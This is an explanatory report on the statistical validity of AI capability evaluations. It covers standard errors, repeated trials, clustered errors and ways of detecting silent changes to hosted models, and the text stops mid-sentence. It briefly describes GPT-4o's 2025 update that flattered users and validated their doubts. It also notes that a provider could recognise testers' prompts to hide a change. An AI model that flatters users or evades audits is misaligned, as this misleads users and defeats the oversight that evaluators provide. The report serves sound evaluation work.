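# Statistical validity of AI capability evaluations when the tested model changes between runs

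## What does a capability test estimate, and what do cheaper tests assume?

A capability test, often called an evaluation or a benchmark, measures how well an AI model does a certain kind of work, such as answering science questions, repairing software or finding security flaws. AI developers run these tests before they release a model. Government institutes and outside firms run them too, partly to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Their answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a tester collects a limited number of attempts and uses them to estimate how often the model would succeed.

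Attempts take computing time and human labour, so evaluators use statistical designs that need fewer attempts. These designs work only under certain assumptions, the most basic being that the model stays the same during testing. Companies that host models revise them often, sometimes without changing the name. A tester who runs fewer attempts therefore has to check whether the result still holds for the model people use now.

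### From items to a score

Suppose a science test has 200 questions, with 20 in biology, 90 in physics and 90 in chemistry. These numbers are invented, but GPQA-Diamond, a common public benchmark, covers the same three subjects. The tester puts each question to the model five times, which makes 1,000 attempts, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. The model gets 80 of 100 attempts right in biology, 405 of 450 in physics and 315 of 450 in chemistry. Its headline score is therefore 800 out of 1,000, or 80 percent.

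Each question is an item, and each attempt at an item is a trial. The three subjects are categories, meaning groups of items that measure one capability or one kind of risk. An item's pass rate is the probability that a trial succeeds, and it can differ from item to item. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the example of 90 percent on one task and 50 percent on another. A category's pass rate is the average over its items. Pass rates can't be observed directly, so *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing test scores, describes an evaluation as an experiment whose result is a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity.

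The pass rate also depends on the harness, which is everything around the model in the test, including the prompts, the tools, the limits on time or length, the agent's environment and the scoring code. Anthropic points out that a test of an agent measures the harness and the model together. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, write the observed result on an item as the sum of the model's underlying capability on that item, random error, and shifts from the phrasing of the question, from settings such as the randomness of sampling, and from context such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). More trials average out the random error but not the shifts, which repeat in every trial under the same settings.

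The model also needs an exact name. A snapshot is one fixed set of model weights, the numbers that training produced, and is usually labeled with a date or version number. Most outside testers don't have access to the weights. They send questions to an endpoint, a named address where a company's servers accept requests and return answers, and the company decides what runs under that name.

### How precise is the score?

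If every trial succeeds with the same probability *p*, and the *n* trials are independent of one another, the standard error of the observed proportion is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value due to chance alone. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true value in about 95 percent of repetitions of the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, as an example. If a model solves half of them, the standard error of its score is about 4 percentage points. If a tester compares two such models and treats their scores as independent, the scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, because both scores have sampling error.

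The standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many trials. Reducing it from 4 points to 2 on a test like HumanEval would take 656 problems, and reducing it to 1 point would take more than 2,600. This is the source of most of the interest in designs that need fewer trials for the same precision.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In the science test, *n* is either the 1,000 trials or the 200 items, depending on what the tester wants to know. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues name the two possible aims in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026 as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on exactly the items in the test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential items similar to them.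 The best single estimate can be the same for both, here 80 percent, but the uncertainty around it differs.

For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, and the only source of error is luck within the trials. For generalized accuracy there is a second source, since another equally good set of 200 questions might have been easier or harder. Wang calls the first source prediction noise and the second data noise. With *N* items, *K* trials on each, and *p<sub>i</sub>* for the pass rate of item *i*, the two standard errors are

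$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{NK}}$$

$$SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of } p_i}{N} + \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{NK}}$$

The two numerators always add up to *p*(1−*p*), which is 0.16 in the example. Suppose 0.10 of that comes from differences between items and 0.06 from luck within items. Then the standard error is about 0.8 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.4 points for generalized accuracy. Putting *n* = 1,000 into the simple formula gives 1.3 points, which is too high for benchmark accuracy and too low for generalized accuracy.

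Running four times as many trials halves the error only for benchmark accuracy. If the tester goes from five trials per item to twenty, the error in benchmark accuracy falls to 0.4 points, but the error in generalized accuracy falls only from 2.4 to 2.3. Most of that error comes from differences between items, and only adding new items reduces that part.

Evaluators often ignore the distinction and compute one interval from the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of AI 800-3, explains that this interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. AI 800-3 also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. These regressions can narrow the interval for generalized accuracy, but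 they require more assumptions about the data.

Which accuracy matters depends on the decision. Benchmark accuracy is enough when the questions themselves are the goal, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. Someone who wants to know whether a model can help with dangerous biology needs generalized accuracy, because they care about far more than the 20 biology items in the test. Benchmark accuracy is also enough for a tester who only wants to know whether a model has changed since last month, because if the pass rates on the same 200 items have moved, something has changed, regardless of what wider population the items represent.

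### Three ways to save trials, and three assumptions

The standard advice is to run several trials per item and to do a power analysis, which calculates before the test how many items are needed to detect a difference of a given size. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends both. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union. The guide also tells evaluators to weigh these recommendations against cost, and it leaves open whether less compute-intensive versions of a test count as good practice.

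A tester can run fewer trials by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once they meet a rule fixed in advance. A model that is clearly above or below a threshold then needs few trials.

A tester can also use older models' results to learn which items are hard and which ones models tend to get right or wrong together. The tester then runs the new model on a small subset of items and predicts its results on the rest.

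The tester can also run more trials in categories where outcomes vary a lot or where a mistake would have serious consequences, and fewer in categories where outcomes are predictable.

All three savings depend on assumptions that a large, evenly spread test can partly do without. Stationarity is the assumption that each item's pass rate stays the same across the trials that the tester combines or compares. If it fails, the score averages the results of different models. For example, 500 trials at a pass rate of 80 percent followed by 500 at 70 percent give a score of about 75 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 72 to 78 percent that contains neither rate. A tester who borrows data from older models must also assume that the old pattern of easy and hard items holds for the new model.

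Independence means that, once the pass rates are known, one trial's outcome gives no information about another's. Five trials on a very hard item will mostly fail together, but the item's low pass rate explains that, so the trials can still be independent. A server fault that spoils fifty trials in a row breaks independence, because no pass rate explains those failures. When trials are linked in this way, 1,000 of them hold only as much information as a smaller number of independent trials, and an interval that assumes independence is too narrow. Reliability calculations often make the same assumption. Anthropic computes that an agent with a 75 percent pass rate succeeds three times in a row about 42 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), which is correct only if the trials are independent.

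The third assumption is the planner's guess about the pass rates. The standard error depends on the pass rate *p*, but the planner has to choose the number of trials *n* before anyone knows *p*. To reach a standard error of 1 point with independent trials, the planner needs 475 trials if the pass rate is 95 percent, 1,600 if it is 80 percent and 2,500 if it is 50 percent. Planning for 50 percent guarantees enough trials whatever the pass rate, but it also requires the most, so much of the saving in a smaller test comes from assuming a pass rate away from 50 percent. If the guess is wrong, the tester gets less precision than planned or runs trials that add little.

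### What can change, and what the tester can see

Four kinds of change that can break stationarity are worth distinguishing, because testers find out about them in different ways. The score alone does not show which one occurred.

The easiest change to notice is a new version under a new name. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company's public list of changes for developers, records the release of GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and of GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. It is an open question how much of the testing done on GPT-6 Sol still applies to GPT-6.1 Sol.

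New weights can also appear under an old name. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses; the company replaced the snapshot behind it on 7 October 2026 and promises to keep doing so regularly. Google has similar "latest" names for its Gemini models and gives two weeks' notice by email before it swaps the model behind one. The tester's requests look the same before and after a swap, so a tester who misses the notice can detect the swap only from the model's answers. Using a name that the company ties to one snapshot avoids most of this problem, but some companies make stronger promises than others. Google's documentation says its stable models "usually don't change", while Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to keeping the weights behind a model's full name fixed for as long as the name exists.

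Even when a model's weights are fixed, its system prompt can change, and so can the hardware and software that serve it to customers. According to Anthropic's page, the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under a fixed model name, and this may occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Companies announce some of these changes. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster and stated that the weights were unchanged. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a fault in how they took in images and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Image evaluations run on 23 and 26 September would therefore cover different systems under the same model name.

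A tester is unlikely to see a serving change directly unless it is announced. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its guide that software faults, wrong settings or quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory) can degrade a model in ways that aggregate results hardly show. Two providers can also serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The guide recommends first running a small set of items and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. This check will catch a large fault but probably miss a small one.

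Testers normally make any changes to the harness themselves, so they can identify them if someone recorded the prompts, settings and code version for each run. This is less true when the company that runs the model also runs the harness. In September 2026 OpenAI opened the Agents API, a service in which it manages the harness for customers. On 30 October it made the service condense long conversations in the background by default. Testers who relied on the default then had a different harness, even though they had not changed their own code.

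## Does the model behind a fixed name stay the same?

A changelog lists only the changes a company chooses to announce. To find the others, someone has to send the same request to the same endpoint for months and watch for shifts in the answers. The few teams that have done so found that an endpoint usually stays the same during a two-week test. A change between two tests six months apart is much more likely, and the risk depends heavily on the company running the endpoint.

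### How often do endpoints change?

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest few. The team sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded these log probabilities. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and most other modifications alter weights throughout a model, so they shift the log probabilities even for an unrelated prompt.

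The log probabilities also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because a server processes many users' requests together and the mix slightly affects the arithmetic. The test therefore compares averages. It takes the same number of responses from two periods, computes each token's average log probability in each period, and measures the average size of the shift:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

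Here *m* is the number of different tokens in the returned lists, and the two terms inside the bars are the averages for token *i* in the first and second periods. A permutation test shows how large *S* could get by chance. It repeatedly pools the responses, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes *S*. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the real split into "before" and "after" is equivalent to a random split. The share of random splits with an *S* at least as large as the real one is the p-value, the probability of a shift at least this large if the endpoint hasn't changed.

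The team could not verify which alarms on live endpoints were real, so it used a much stricter rule there. It compared adjacent windows of 24 responses and reported a change only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above 1.0. An *S* of 1.0 means that a typical token on the list became more or less likely by a factor of about 2.7.

Even so, the team found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven providers. It monitored all its endpoints for a combined 42.8 endpoint-years, so the average rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint-year. The rate was 2.2 at Fireworks, 1.9 at Lambda, 0.9 at Nebius and 0.4 at xAI. The team found no suspected changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints in 6.9 endpoint-years.

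If changes arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one change in *t* years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

| Changes per endpoint-year | Chance of a change during a two-week run | Chance of a change between runs six months apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (upper limit for OpenAI) | 2% | 20% |
| 0.86 (all providers) | 3% | 35% |
| 1 | 4% | 39% |
| 2.2 (Fireworks) | 8% | 67% |

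The first row is there because seeing zero changes in 6.9 endpoint-years doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the true rate were anything up to 0.43 changes a year, there would still be at least a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. The Fireworks figure is also uncertain because it comes from just nine changes, which are consistent with a rate of about 1 to 4 a year.

The constant rate is a strong assumption. The team watched the average endpoint for less than three months, so the six-month figures are extrapolations. The formula also assumes that all endpoints change at the same rate. If half of them never changed and the other half changed twice a year, the average would still be one change a year, but a randomly chosen endpoint would have a 32 percent chance of changing within six months instead of 39 percent.

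It is also unclear how many of the 37 changes would have affected a test score. One, at the provider Chutes, left the probabilities unchanged and swapped only the tokens attached to them, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the software splits text. On the other hand, the strict threshold must have missed many smaller shifts. When the team asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

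There is little evidence about the most advanced models. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and host, accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, and the ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.27 per endpoint per year, which implies a 12 percent chance of at least one change on an endpoint over six months. Azure had a change on GPT-4o, while OpenAI's own endpoint for a dated GPT-4o snapshot showed none between June and December 2025.

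A second count, using a different method, was higher. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, or about 2.4 per endpoint-year. The provider Together AI had announced one of these changes in its changelog. It was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters.

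### Evidence of stability, and a "refuted" drift hypothesis

OpenAI's clean record is the best evidence that the model behind a fixed name stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides some further evidence. Sunkavalli had twelve models grade student essays through Amazon's Bedrock service and checked for changes by having each model regrade the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, at the change of day and at the end. The checks found no shift in grades, but they did show that one model, Claude Sonnet 4, had become unavailable partway through.

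Finding no changes is weak evidence against the higher rates, because the checks covered so little time. Even if collection had lasted a full week, twelve endpoints that each changed once a year would together produce only about 0.2 changes on average.

Sunkavalli also reports having refuted a hypothesis of "silent drift", but the test compared openly different versions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, so it has no bearing on hidden changes under a fixed name. Under the hypothesis, a new version would grade more harshly or more leniently while agreeing with human graders as well as before, so the usual agreement statistics would miss the shift. All five version changes did alter the harshness, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. But agreement with humans also clearly changed in four of the five, and Sunkavalli could not show that it had stayed the same in the fifth.

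### OpenAI's fingerprint field

OpenAI's older interface returns a short code, system_fingerprint, with each response. The company says it identifies the backend configuration that handled the request. If the code stayed constant, a tester could use it to confirm that nothing had changed. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026 from six model names, four of them dated snapshots. They kept the prompt, settings, account and network address the same.

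Every name had many distinct codes, from 37 for the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-05-13 to 223 for the undated name gpt-4.1. The dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 had 163. No single code appeared in more than 18.8 percent of any name's responses.

A new code doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. OpenAI has never published exactly what the code depends on, and it now marks the field as deprecated. A different server type or software build could produce a new code without changing the weights or the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded only the codes and didn't test whether answers changed with them. They found 129 codes for gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Log-probability tracking had detected no change in the same snapshot over six months of the previous year. The periods differ, but most new codes probably reflect changes too small to matter for a test score.

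The study rules out using the field to certify that the model is unchanged. It also shows that a dated name covers many serving configurations at once. Results can still be stationary if the mix of configurations stays about the same, in which case a tester measures an average over the mix. If the mix drifts and the configurations differ in quality, the average drifts too.

### Two documented incidents

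In two cases the company itself has explained what changed and when.

GPT-4o in ChatGPT changed in April 2025 but kept the same name throughout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began to roll out an update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It was one of five major updates under that name in about a year.

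Anyone who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT throughout that week would have mixed results from at least three systems: the old model, the new model, and the new model with a revised system prompt. Someone who tested the week before and the week after would have tested the old model both times. The formula above counts such reversed changes as changes, so it somewhat overstates the chance that two distant runs measured different systems.

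Whether the update broke stationarity also depends on the test. OpenAI writes that its offline evaluations of areas such as mathematics and coding generally looked good before the launch, and that it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. The update might well have left the results of a mathematics test running at the time unaffected, but it would have changed the results of a test of whether the model contradicts mistaken users.

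The second case, described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), involved three faults in the systems that serve Claude models, but no new model. The first fault began on 5 August 2025 and sent 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic began to increase that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. The second fault, a wrong setting, began on 25 August and put stray characters into some answers, such as Thai script in a reply to an English question. Code deployed around the same time exposed the third, a compiler bug that could discard the most probable next token.

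The chance of detecting the routing fault depends on the share of trials misrouted. Suppose that misrouted trials succeed 60 percent of the time instead of 80 percent (Anthropic gives no such figure). If 0.8 percent of trials are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. Nobody would notice that drop, because two runs of the 1,000-trial science test from the previous section could differ by about 1.1 points through luck alone. If 16 percent are misrouted, the score falls by 3.2 points, which a comparison of the two runs would probably detect if the second run fell within the hour when misrouting reached that rate.

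The fault also affected some customers much more than others. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. This threatens the independence of trials as well as stationarity. The access route mattered even more, with misrouting peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. Two testers using the same model name could therefore have had quite different experiences in the same week.

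Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, the company wrote in a status page post, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. A tester who finished a run in August had no public explanation to consult at the time.

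### The same weights at different providers

With an open-weight model, a tester also has to choose among the companies that host it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports results for several open models, each run four times per provider on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. Scores differed between providers for every model, and the largest differences it describes were for GLM-4.6. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* takes that model's scores from Epoch's chart of 15 providers: the best reached around 80 percent, and two were below 40 percent.

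These gaps are too large to come from differences in the model's capability. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as a wrong answer if it still failed. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others cut answers off early. Epoch says it doesn't normally score errors this way on its public benchmark page, but did so here to show how much trouble a provider can cause. An evaluator who reruns failed requests until they succeed would see smaller gaps.

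In August 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared providers' endpoints with a reference, the official weights run on its own machines. For GLM-5.2, the endpoints with the tightest limits on output length scored half the reference or less on 250 hard science questions. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22 percent on a tool-use test, compared with 37 percent for the reference. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error, so providers can avoid large losses.

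When a tester sends requests through a gateway that picks the provider, differences between providers can look like changes in the model over time. These differences also give a reason to doubt that endpoints change at a constant rate. Epoch found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models, and notes that new releases often have bugs that are fixed later. Evaluators want to test a new model as soon as it appears, which is probably when its endpoints change most.

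### Ways to detect a change

Log-probability tracking is the cheapest method. Chauvin and colleagues tested how small a change it can detect, using 290 altered versions of five small open models. They measured success by the probability that an altered model produces a larger test statistic than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, while repeating 100 algebra questions from a benchmark reached 0.878 and cost more than 2,000 times as much. The main obstacle is that only 23 percent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

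The method is also poor at detecting faults that affect a small share of traffic. If 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted at random, a window of 24 requests would include a misrouted one only about 18 percent of the time, and a single odd response barely changes the average.

Border inputs do a similar job with nothing except the text of the answers. They are prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice between tokens. If *d* is the gap between the two tokens' scores and *T* is the temperature, and no other token is in contention, the model picks the leading token with probability

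$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

When two tokens' logits tie exactly, the split between them is 50–50 at any temperature. If a small update opens a gap of 0.01, the leading token's share rises to only 50.25 percent at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995 percent at 0.001. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the weights can therefore turn an even mix of two answers into almost always the same answer.

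To find such prompts, Chauvin and colleagues sent short random inputs three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one on 73 to 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how extensively they searched. They sampled each of these prompts 50 times as a baseline, then used five prompts with three samples each for every later check. When two answers are equally likely, three samples will be identical a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed, so one prompt on one day is weak evidence of a change. In the live study, the team counted a change only if the average over the prompts stayed shifted for at least four days.

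Output-distribution tests, also called model equality tests, check whether an endpoint's responses could have come from a particular model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take one response per prompt from the endpoint and many from a trusted copy of the model on their own machines. They use the trusted copy to score how predictable the words in each response are, then record where the endpoint's response ranks among the copy's. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a cluster of ranks at one end indicates a difference. In their experiments, this test detected compressed versions of a model better than earlier tests did.

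That result depends on knowing the provider's settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, raised the detection threshold until legitimate variation in temperature, word-repetition penalties and system prompts no longer triggered an alarm. At that threshold, the rank test and an older equality test had no power to detect an endpoint that answered 10 percent of 200 requests with another model. The paper's own method adjusts for a shift common to all responses, then counts the individual responses that still look unusual. It caught this kind of substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, but never in one of the other three.

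This tolerance can be a drawback when evaluating capability, because a new system prompt or temperature can change the pass rate even if the provider isn't cheating. The tests for cheating also need the model's weights to run a reference copy, so outside testers can't use them on closed models. Those testers can only compare an endpoint's outputs with its earlier outputs.

Fixed check items are the most direct approach. The tester reruns the same small set of items on a schedule and watches the score. A cumulative-sum chart adds up small shortfalls that would be unremarkable one at a time:

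$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \frac{\mu - x_t}{\sigma} - 0.5\right)$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the score on check *t*, μ is the usual score and σ is its standard deviation. The tester raises an alarm when *W* passes a limit such as 5. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general form of this monitoring, in which the tester sets the limit to control false alarms. With these values and independent, normally distributed scores, a false alarm occurs about once in 900 checks, and a drop of one standard deviation triggers the alarm after about ten checks.

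If the tester runs 100 items from the science test once a day, the daily score has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so catching a 2.4-point drop takes about ten days and 1,000 trials. That is as many trials as the original test, and it assumes the tester already knows the normal score precisely. Larger shifts take fewer trials to find. Sunkavalli calculated that regrading 20 essays would catch four of the five version changes at least 86 percent of the time, while the smallest change needed about 100 essays.

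Attestation would give testers proof of whether the model has changed, so they wouldn't have to guess. The provider runs the model inside a protected area of the hardware, registers the weights and settings at the start, and signs each answer with a key tied to them. Changing the registered weights or settings then produces a different certificate. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that this requires the provider's cooperation and key-management systems that don't yet exist for AI, and that it fails if the provider controls the whole certification process. Still, it is the only one of these methods that could stop a determined provider from hiding a change. With the others, the provider could learn to recognise the tester's prompts and answer those as before.

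| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Smallest change detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | An endpoint that returns log probabilities | 14 cents a year for hourly checks | One step of fine-tuning |
| Border inputs | Text output | 2.20 dollars a year for hourly checks | One step of fine-tuning, slightly less reliably |
| Output-distribution test (*API-TAIL*) | Text output and a copy of the weights | Under 16 cents and 2 to 8 minutes of computing per check | Another model answering 10% of requests, in most settings |
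| Check items (Sunkavalli's essays) | Text output and a scoring method | About 25 cents per check of 20 essays | 45 points in 1,000 with 20 essays, 19 points with 100 |
| Attestation | The provider's cooperation and special hardware | Falls mainly on the provider | Any change to the registered configuration |

The first two methods use so few resources that a tester could leave one running before, during and after every test. Neither can distinguish a harmless software upgrade from a loss of ability, so an alarm is a reason to run the check items and see whether the pass rates have moved. The alarm also provides a date, so the tester can score the trials before and after it separately, which isn't possible if the only record is a model name and a final percentage.

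## Are the trials independent of one another?

Trials can depend on one another even if the model never changes. Repeats of one item share that item's difficulty. Some items come in families, such as questions about the same passage. Requests share servers, caches and time limits. The test items may also have influenced the model, either through its training data or because developers kept checking new versions against the same test. Statisticians have standard corrections for repeats and families, but the tester has to collect the data differently to address shared infrastructure and the test's influence on the model.

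### Repeats of one item

Suppose *N* items each get *K* trials, and let *p* be the average pass rate. If the items are a random sample, one trial on a randomly chosen item has variance *p*(1−*p*). Two trials on different items are uncorrelated. Two trials on the same item share its pass rate *p<sub>i</sub>*, so their covariance equals the variance of *p<sub>i</sub>* across items. Dividing that covariance by the variance of a single trial gives the intraclass correlation:

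$$r = \frac{\text{variance of } p_i}{p(1-p)}$$

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between items. It is 0 if all items have the same pass rate and 1 if every item either always passes or always fails.

The score is the sum of *NK* outcomes divided by *NK*. The variance of the sum contains *NK* single-trial variances, plus one covariance for each of the *NK*(*K*−1) ordered pairs of trials on the same item:

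$$\text{Var}_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{NK\,p(1-p) + NK(K-1)\,r\,p(1-p)}{(NK)^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{NK}\,\bigl[1+(K-1)r\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the amount by which repetition inflates the variance compared with *NK* independent trials on different items. The formula applies to generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, only the luck within items remains:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{NK}\,(1-r)$$

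Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive the same split differently in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. They first hold the pass rates fixed and average the chance variation within items, then add the variation between items.

If an evaluation runs 10 trials on each of 100 items, with an average pass rate of 0.5 and an intraclass correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4.

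| Calculation | Variance multiplied by | Standard error | 95% interval around 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: 1,000 independent trials | 1 | 1.6 points | 47 to 53% |
| Generalized accuracy | 6.4 | 4.0 points | 42 to 58% |
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.4 | 1.0 point | 48 to 52% |

The naive figure is too small for generalized accuracy because it is calculated as if the tester had drawn 1,000 items from the population, when the tester drew only 100. The 1,000 trials estimate generalized accuracy with about as much precision as 156 independent ones. The naive figure is too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes differences in difficulty between items as random variation, although those differences would be the same if the tester ran the test again. Whenever *r* lies between 0 and 1 and there is more than one trial per item, the naive figure falls between the two correct ones.

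Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured these quantities on real models. They gave 99 recent LeetCode programming problems to 16 models with two different prompts and ran each combination five times, for 15,840 runs in all. LeetCode's judge marked every solution. With the more detailed prompt, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across the 14 models with consistent settings, with a median of 0.74. Pooling all the runs gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for these 99. In a simulation matched to one of the models, pooled 95 percent intervals contained the population average only 67 percent of the time. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

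The study also asks how much repetition can achieve. Going from one run per problem to infinitely many divides the variance of generalized accuracy by at most

$$1+\frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{\text{variance of } p_i} = \frac{1}{r}$$

Zhou and colleagues call this the variance ceiling. The median across models was 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow the typical model's interval by only 14 percent. For the model with the most random variation, it would narrow the interval by 23 percent. Repetition helps little because, on average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80 percent of problems.

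Extra runs make more sense when new problems are expensive. By the study's estimate, repetition becomes worthwhile once a new verified problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as one generation, and five runs are optimal when it costs about 88 times as much. Two or three runs are still worth doing on any test, since *r* can't be estimated from one.

These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, which keeps answers fairly repeatable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case where repetition helps more. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *r* is one third, and four runs per question halve the variance. He advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. On a true/false test with those pass rates, a temperature of zero makes the model always right or always wrong on each question. This removes the variation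 between runs, so repetition no longer helps, but it triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

### Families of similar items

Questions about the same passage tend to succeed or fail together, much like repeats of one question. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, for tests built this way. The tester puts related questions into clusters and adds the products of their deviations from the mean to the ordinary squared standard error:

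$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s)$$

Here *n* is the number of questions, *s<sub>ic</sub>* is the score on question *i* in cluster *c*, and *s̄* is the overall average. If the scores on two questions in a cluster are both above or both below average, the product of their deviations from *s̄* is positive and the standard error grows. If questions within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

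Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratio gives the design effect. For DROP it is 9.3, so its 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H loses much less information, partly because it has only three or four questions per passage. The tester has to calculate the correction for each test rather than assume it from the format.

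The same formula works for repeated trials if the tester treats each item as a cluster. It then gives a standard error of 4.0 points, as in the earlier example. An ordinary standard error computed from the 100 item averages is the same. For benchmark accuracy, the tester doesn't need to widen the interval just because some questions are similar.

Clustering works only for families the tester knows about. Ten hacking tasks that all depend on the same obscure tool form a family even if the file lists them separately. Milletarì and Kundu assume in their derivation that tasks are drawn independently, and they warn that related or deliberately selected tasks may need a different sampling model. Running more attempts on the same tasks doesn't correct for an unrepresentative mix.

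### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Clustered standard errors correct the interval and leave the score alone. A hierarchical model estimates all the levels together: trials within items, items within categories, and categories within the whole test. The UK AI Security Institute developed a software package for this purpose, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe in *HiBayES*. In its simplest form, the number of correct answers in category *j* follows

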